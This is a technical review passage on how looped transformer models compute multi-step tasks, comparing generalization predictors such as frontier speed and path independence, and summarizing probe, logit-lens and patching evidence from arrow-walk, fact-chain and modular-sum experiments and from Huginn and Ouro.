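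| Growth | Likely procedure | Example at n = 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | A shortcut, or gradual refinement of one answer | 3, 3, 3 loops |
| Logarithmic | A parallel scan | 3, 4, 5 loops |
| Linear | Step by step | 4, 8, 16 loops at two positions per loop |

To calibrate the measure, Zhang and colleagues used parity models that receive one new bit per loop and so cannot finish early. Convergence time grew by 1.00 loop per bit, as expected. The calibration for flat growth is less convincing. Their introduction describes the shortcut controls as flat, but the reported controls, parity models with a fixed number of loops, had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths they solved, although the loop limit must eventually stop that growth.

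The method needs solved inputs of at least three lengths, so it cannot classify a model that fails just beyond its training lengths. It also measures when the answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the model computes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked two models by patching, replacing the state at one position and loop with a state from another input. This caused errors at later positions that the frontier had not yet reached, but not at those it had already passed. The boundary between the two groups moved at the frontier's measured speed.

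Measuring each position separately is also useful in language models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged when its state changes by less than 2 percent in a loop. Tokens converged at different loops, and the loop at which a token converged correlated only weakly with its position (0.14). Because this test tracks only the state, it doesn't show when the answer stops changing.

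### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed another predictor of success on harder problems. A model is path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The update x ← (x + 1)/2 has this property because it always approaches 1, but x ← x + 1 does not. Their test works as follows:

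1. Run the model on two inputs until both states settle.
2. Run it on each input again, starting from the other input's settled state.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity between the two end states, and average the results.

On 64-bit prefix parity, a network with a path-independence score of 0.99 got every answer right, while one with a score of 0.62 got about 67 percent right. Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 networks with random starting states for half the examples, which raised both scores and accuracy. Penalizing path independence lowered both.

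However, the score does not identify the algorithm. A shortcut that always computes the same wrong answer from a given input is path independent. The hop-by-hop rule for the arrow task need not be, because a state with no hops left does not change. A model that follows this rule exactly, without re-injection, would keep another query's answer if it started from that query's finished state.

### Which measures predict generalization

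Zhang and colleagues compared these measures on three groups of 16 models, with only the seed varying within a group. They computed each measure on inputs of up to 32 symbols and correlated it with accuracy on longer inputs. "Frontier completion" is how much of a 32-symbol input the frontier solves within the scheduled loops. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Measure | S₄, logarithmic schedule | A₅, T = n | Parity, T = n |
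|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | 0.87 | undefined | 0.38 |
| Frontier completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive loops' local effects | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

With only 16 models, two unrelated measures would have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in 20. In every group, the best predictor was a frontier measure rather than path independence.

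The older measures did correlate with generalization on A₅, where some runs learn to chain operations and the rest get stuck at the second position. Models whose loops looked more alike generalized worse, probably because the stuck models settle early. Higher path independence also correlated with worse generalization on A₅, so a high score can come from a model that quickly settles on wrong answers. On S₄, similarity between the loops' local effects predicted worse generalization too.

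The advantage of frontier completion is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the measure is close to plain accuracy at the longest training length. On A₅, any measure of training accuracy would separate the stuck models from the others. Also, the test lengths are 64 and 128 in the main text but 32 and 64 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, part of the outcome was measured at a length used in training.

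Zhang and colleagues list the slope of convergence time among the predictors but give no correlation for it in these three groups. Their direct evidence that it predicts generalization comes from a small set of parity models, which ranked in the same order by slope as by accuracy on longer inputs.

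## What trained loops have been found to compute

Most trained loops examined on the arrow task pass through the intermediate nodes in order. Results on other tasks are less regular, and researchers have so far found little step structure in looped language models.

### The arrow task, hop by hop

The table gives the first layer at which Sesodia and colleagues could decode each node of a four-hop walk using probes. It covers one run of each architecture at a learning rate of 0.0003.

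| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer block looped eight times | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

In the looped model, these layers fall in loops 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it makes one hop per loop after the first. In the untied model, no node beyond the start is readable for 25 layers, and then all four appear within five layers. Two more untied runs looked much the same, except that the first hop became readable at layer 17 in one of them. The untied model seems to take the steps too, but mostly in its last layers. Without weight tying, a model can learn the lookup in its last layers alone, which may explain this. The extra loss on intermediate layers spread out the untied model's hops, to layers 10, 17, 22 and 24 in one run.

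The pace of a looped model depends on how many loops it has. On eight-hop walks, the probes found these patterns:

| Block | Loops | Progress of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| Four layers | 8 | Two loops for the first hop, later two hops in one loop, finished by loop 8 |
| Eight layers | 4 | Several hops in a single loop, finished in loop 4 |

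The models also seem to walk forwards even when the backward route is shorter. In the one run that Sesodia and colleagues checked on 12-hop walks, probes read all 12 forward nodes with selectivity of at least 0.92, but their selectivity never exceeded 0.29 on the three nodes of the four-hop backward route.

The logit lens gave similar results in one run with eight loops. The probability that the output layer assigned to the node of hop t rose from 0.53 after loop 4 to 1.00 after loop 7, and nodes the walk had already passed got at most 0.10. A probe could still decode a passed node for about two more loops. But the lens tracked the walk in only one run per loop count. In the other runs it showed only the final answer, although the probes could decode the intermediate nodes in most of them.

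Patching showed that later loops depend on these states. When the donor had the same arrows, patching after loop 2 made the model always give the donor's answer on six-hop walks in two of three runs. In the third run, patching after loop 6 did the same. In the harder test, where the donor had different arrows, one of the five eight-loop runs gave the predicted answer in 19 percent of cases, and the other four did so in at most 6 percent, the level of guessing. No 16-loop run passed this test either. The probes show an ordered walk, but the patches do not confirm that each loop reads a node from the state and follows its arrow.

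### Chains of memorized facts

The evidence is stronger for a model that has to recall its facts from its weights. Using linear probes on the released models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Massoli and colleagues could decode the intermediate entities in chain order, both in the model trained with six loops and in the one trained with random loop counts. In the six-loop model, earlier entities stayed decodable after later ones appeared, but in the other model they faded.

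Massoli and colleagues then patched the six-loop model on ten-hop chains. They replaced only the part of the state that the probes used to identify the latest entity the model had worked out. The replacement came from a donor question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. Patches at the start of loops 2 to 5 produced the donor's answer in roughly 79 to 97 percent of cases, at least 67 percentage points more often than random changes of the same size. At loop 1, random changes already produced that answer in 51 percent of cases, so success there is weaker evidence about the directions the probes used.

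The timing makes it unlikely that the patch carried over a finished answer. After patches at loops 1 to 4, the model gave the new answer in at most 0.4 percent of cases before loop 5 and in 77 to 98 percent at loop 5. Intermediate entities changed first. One loop after a patch at loops 2 to 4, the probes read the next two entities on the donor's chain correctly in 81 to 98 percent of cases and the third in 31 to 71 percent, while the fourth hardly changed. One loop of four layers therefore carries a change two or three hops down the chain.

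Massoli and colleagues also tested donors that had reached the same entity by a different route. The original answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 percent of cases, so the later loops seem to depend on the entity but not on how the model found it.

### Two procedures for the same task

Models that solve the same task step by step can organize the computation differently. *Beyond the Training Horizon* compares two designs on questions that also chain memorized relations. For example, the question "Ana, teacher, sister, boss" means "Who is the boss of the sister of Ana's teacher?"

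The first design re-injects the question at every loop, matches the loop count to the length of the question and reads the answer at a marker after the last relation. The model stores the current entity at that marker and overwrites it as it goes, so the marker holds the teacher, then the teacher's sister, then the sister's boss. Attention from the marker moves along the question by one relation per loop.

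The second design takes in the question only once, uses random loop counts in training and reads the answer from a padding position at the end. The model writes each entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, so the teacher appears at the word "teacher", the sister at "sister" and the boss at "boss". Each loop extends the chain of resolved entities by one or two positions.

Liang and colleagues tested both accounts on 14-hop questions, using models trained on at most 11 hops. In the first design, the logit lens decoded the right entity at the marker every time, and almost never at the relations. In the second, the lens assigned average probabilities of 0.90 to 0.92 to the right entities at positions 12 and 13.

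The first model also passed the kind of patching test that the arrow-task models mostly failed. Liang and colleagues copied the marker's state from one question (the donor) into another with different relations (the receiver), and the model applied the receiver's next relation to the donor's entity. On questions with 19 relations, it produced the correct entity 100 percent of the time at hop 5, 94 percent at hop 11 and 95 percent at hop 14. This is direct evidence for a reusable step, because neither question alone would produce that entity.

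In the second design, the donor had a different starting entity but the same relations. After a patch at position 5, the entity at position 6 followed the donor's chain in 91 percent of cases, and the final answer followed it in 73 percent. Ordinary accuracy was 86 percent.

The comparison doesn't show what causes the difference, because the designs also differ in normalization, in which positions can attend to which, and in where the model gives its answer. Someone who looked only at the answer position would find all the intermediate entities in the first model but miss most of them in the second.

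### Readable values that the model cannot use

The second design produced states that the lens could read but the model could hardly use. To find out what had changed, Liang and colleagues saved the state that held the second entity of a chain twice, once when the entity first became readable (the fresh copy) and again five loops later (the aged copy).

They then placed each copy at the frontier, where the model was about to apply the next relation. If the model could use the copy, the following position should hold the result of applying that relation to the transplanted entity. The score is the average probability the lens gives to this result at the loop where it is highest.

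| State placed at the frontier | Score for the next hop |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
| Aged | 0.038 |
| Aged, plus the average fresh–aged difference | 0.698 |
| Fresh, minus the same difference | 0.031 |

One fixed vector can therefore make an aged state usable again or a fresh one unusable. It also works beyond the training range. With the adjusted state at position 12, the model gave a probability of 0.555 to the result of the relation at position 13 and 0.056 to the entity that had originally followed in the donor's chain.

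The position that receives the entity must also be in the right state. When Liang and colleagues reset it to its state before the first loop, the score fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the lens could decode the relation there almost perfectly.

In the first design, a similar change marks which relation comes next. Replacing a relation's state with its state from two loops later made the model skip that relation. At hop 14, this lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 9.4 percent. Adding the average difference between the two states restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4 percent.

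The passed nodes that probes could still read on the arrow task may be leftovers of this kind.

### When a model can forget earlier values

Intermediate values can merge in a chain of sums on which Liang and colleagues trained the same two designs. Each step computes

s ← (s × x + 1) mod M.

The input gives the starting value and one multiplier x for each step, and M is fixed. Suppose the last two multipliers are 2 and 3. The table shows how each possible value of s changes over these two steps, for M = 6 and M = 7.

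| s before | M = 6, after × 2 + 1 | M = 6, after × 3 + 1 | M = 7, after × 2 + 1 | M = 7, after × 3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | – | – | 6 | 5 |

With M = 6, the first step leaves only three possible values and the second leaves one, because 2 × 3 is a multiple of 6. The answer is 4 whatever came before, so a model could ignore the rest of the input, however long. With M = 7, all seven values stay distinct, so the answer depends on the whole chain. A prime modulus merges values only if a multiplier is a multiple of the modulus.

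Merging is also common with larger composite moduli. If the multipliers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, the last ten alone determine the answer modulo 50 about 60 percent of the time.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) analyzed merging in CODI, a language model that reasons in continuous vectors. On chains of two or three steps, CODI computed intermediate values in order in those vectors, but often passed the last input to the answer by a more direct route.

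In the looped models, success on longer chains varied with the modulus:

| Design | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Question re-injected at every loop | 11, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 | 19, 29 |
| Question taken in once | 25, 30, 35, 40 | 11, 19, 29, 50 |

For M = 11, the lens could read the first design's intermediate values through most of the run. For M = 50, the model also extrapolated correctly, but the lens could reliably read the right values only near the end. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses merging. The size of the modulus alone can't explain the pattern, because both designs failed at M = 19 and succeeded at 25, 30, 35 and 40.

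Another of their tasks gives less support to the idea that merging makes longer inputs easier. Each step of this task applies one of 8 or 16 functions to a value. In some versions every function was reversible, and in others only half were guaranteed to be, but the same models succeeded in both cases. The first model design always succeeded, and the second succeeded with 8 functions but not with 16.

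The trace at M = 50 could also be weak because the model stores a value as its remainders after division by 2 and by 25, which together determine it modulo 50. The lens detects the value only as a single token, so it could easily miss this code. Probes for the two remainders would test this. Changing an early state would reveal little on inputs where later multipliers erase its effect, because the answer would stay the same even if the model computed every step.

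### One block, different steps

How far a walk advances in one loop depends partly on the state that enters the loop. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, the same model produced some walks that advanced mainly one node per loop and others that advanced mainly two.

The experimenters then tried to control how many hops a loop moves. They let a six-loop model finish an eight-hop walk, froze its weights and inserted a small trained linear layer before one extra loop. The layer adjusted each token's state separately, so it could not look up any arrows. Starting from the same finished walk, the extra loop moved one hop further in 99.6 percent of cases with one version of the layer, compared with 48.2 percent without it, and moved two hops in 98.2 percent with another version.

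Much of this choice depends on attention. The experimenters ran the one-hop and two-hop versions on the same input and swapped only the attention weights in the block's second layer. With the weights from the two-hop run, the one-hop run gave the two-hop answer in 65.9 percent of cases, up from 0.1 percent. The reverse swap raised one-hop answers in the two-hop run from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. These averages come from three models chosen because they already showed both speeds, so other models may not switch as readily.

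The control also weakens over successive loops. Using the one-hop layer before each of two consecutive loops reached the right node in 93.6 percent of cases. In a separate test on new graphs, accuracy had fallen to 56.3 percent by the third loop. The adjusted states may gradually become less suitable for the next lookup, as the aged states in the chain task did.

A lightly fine-tuned version of Ouro behaved similarly. It read sentences about people passing a letter along and had four loops to work out who held it after eight transfers. It got none of 256 questions right without a steering layer and 251 with one. Copying only the steered attention weights of 16 selected heads in the fourth loop gave 248 right answers, while weights taken from the wrong loop gave none. The fine-tuning and the steering layer both taught the model something about this task, so the result shows what Ouro's block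 can do with help but is weak evidence of how Ouro reasons by itself.

### Huginn and Ouro

The main negative result for language models not trained on a step-by-step task concerns Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues gave it arithmetic problems with two operations on one-digit numbers and told it to answer without writing out its steps. It got only 19 percent right. They then examined 67 problems that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 2 × 3 + 1.

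If Huginn worked through the sum one operation at a time, the intermediate result, 6, should rise towards the top of the lens's list of likely tokens before the final result, 7. Both results rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher, although the order reversed around loop 6 in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

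Extra loops also did little for Huginn on longer problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, its accuracy without written working rose from 3.1 percent with four loops to 4.9 percent with 32, and using up to 256 loops did not raise it further. With written working, accuracy reached 24.9 percent under strict marking. If every additional loop could do another step of reasoning, the gains from looping should have been larger.

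Blayney and colleagues looked at the activity inside each loop instead of tracing particular values. They studied Huginn, Ouro, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a version of the language model Llama that others had converted to a looped design. In all except Ouro, the states soon approached a cycle in which each layer of the block produces nearly the same state on every pass. Further loops can then hardly add new steps, which may be why Huginn's accuracy levels off.

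Within a loop, Ouro, Parcae and the converted Llama go through stages much like those of an ordinary transformer. How much attention mixes information between positions varies with depth, and later layers move the state towards a prediction of the next token. Each loop of Ouro resembles a pass through the whole depth of a Llama model. At the start of a later loop, Ouro moves its state away from the predicted token, then back towards it. This looks more like revising an answer repeatedly than like taking one hop per loop.

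Repeating the same stages in every loop is compatible with making one hop per loop, because each hop requires the model to gather information and then transform it. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads and how well the state predicts an answer, but not whether the state's content advances from one intermediate result to the next.

Sesodia and colleagues offer several reasons why Huginn shows less structure than their models. Lu and colleagues studied Huginn only with lenses, which also missed most of the walk in many arrow-task runs. Huginn trained with a random number of loops and with gradients through only the last eight, so it couldn't fit its pace to a fixed loop count. Ordinary text also rarely has one correct intermediate state and, unlike the arrow task, doesn't supply problems of every length.

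Random loop counts alone probably don't explain the difference, because Massoli and colleagues found ordered entities in a model trained that way. The kind of training data seems a more likely cause, but nobody has compared the two by training otherwise identical models.

Newer work on Ouro is also mixed. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) describes later loops redirecting the model's search for facts in two-hop questions, which would be a form of step structure. But *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites an unreviewed analysis of a reasoning version of Ouro that, like the work on Huginn, found no intermediate values with the logit lens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* notes that such studies cover one to three models each, mostly Huginn and Ouro.

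### What a missing trace means

When researchers don't find the intermediate values, the model may have solved the problem without those steps, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. For Huginn there is good reason to suspect the second, because Lu and colleagues read only the last token of each question. According to *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, ordinary language models often work out the middle entity of a two-hop question at an earlier token, and probes on the last token rarely detect intermediate steps. Reading only the last token would also have missed the intermediate entities in the looped model that stored each entity at its relation.

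A shortcut is also plausible, since the same paper cites evidence that models trained from scratch use shortcuts for multi-step arithmetic when they don't write out the steps. Three one-digit numbers allow only 1,000 combinations for each pattern of operations, so Huginn could have memorized some of the answers. Merging is a less likely explanation in a calculation like 2 × 3 + 1, because adding 1 to different intermediate results gives different answers.

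On the arrow task, it is unclear how one of Sesodia and colleagues' runs with 16 loops found its answers. It answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly, yet even the probes could never read hops 2 to 7. A cycle doesn't merge nodes, so the model can't have used a shortcut that relies on merging. It might have combined several hops at once, which is also an exact method. But on four-hop walks, the probes found faint traces of hops 2 and 3, with a selectivity of about 0.3, and the lens at one point gave those two nodes and the answer equal probability. The model may instead have stored a blurred version of the walk.

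Patching could help decide between these readings for Huginn, and Lu and colleagues propose it as a next step. One could copy the model's state partway through the loops on 2 × 4 − 5 into a run of 2 × 3 + 1. If the model then answered 9, it would have added 1 to the 8 from the first run, which neither a memorized answer nor a copied one would produce. An answer of 7 would leave the question open, because the 8 might have been stored at a token the patch did not cover.
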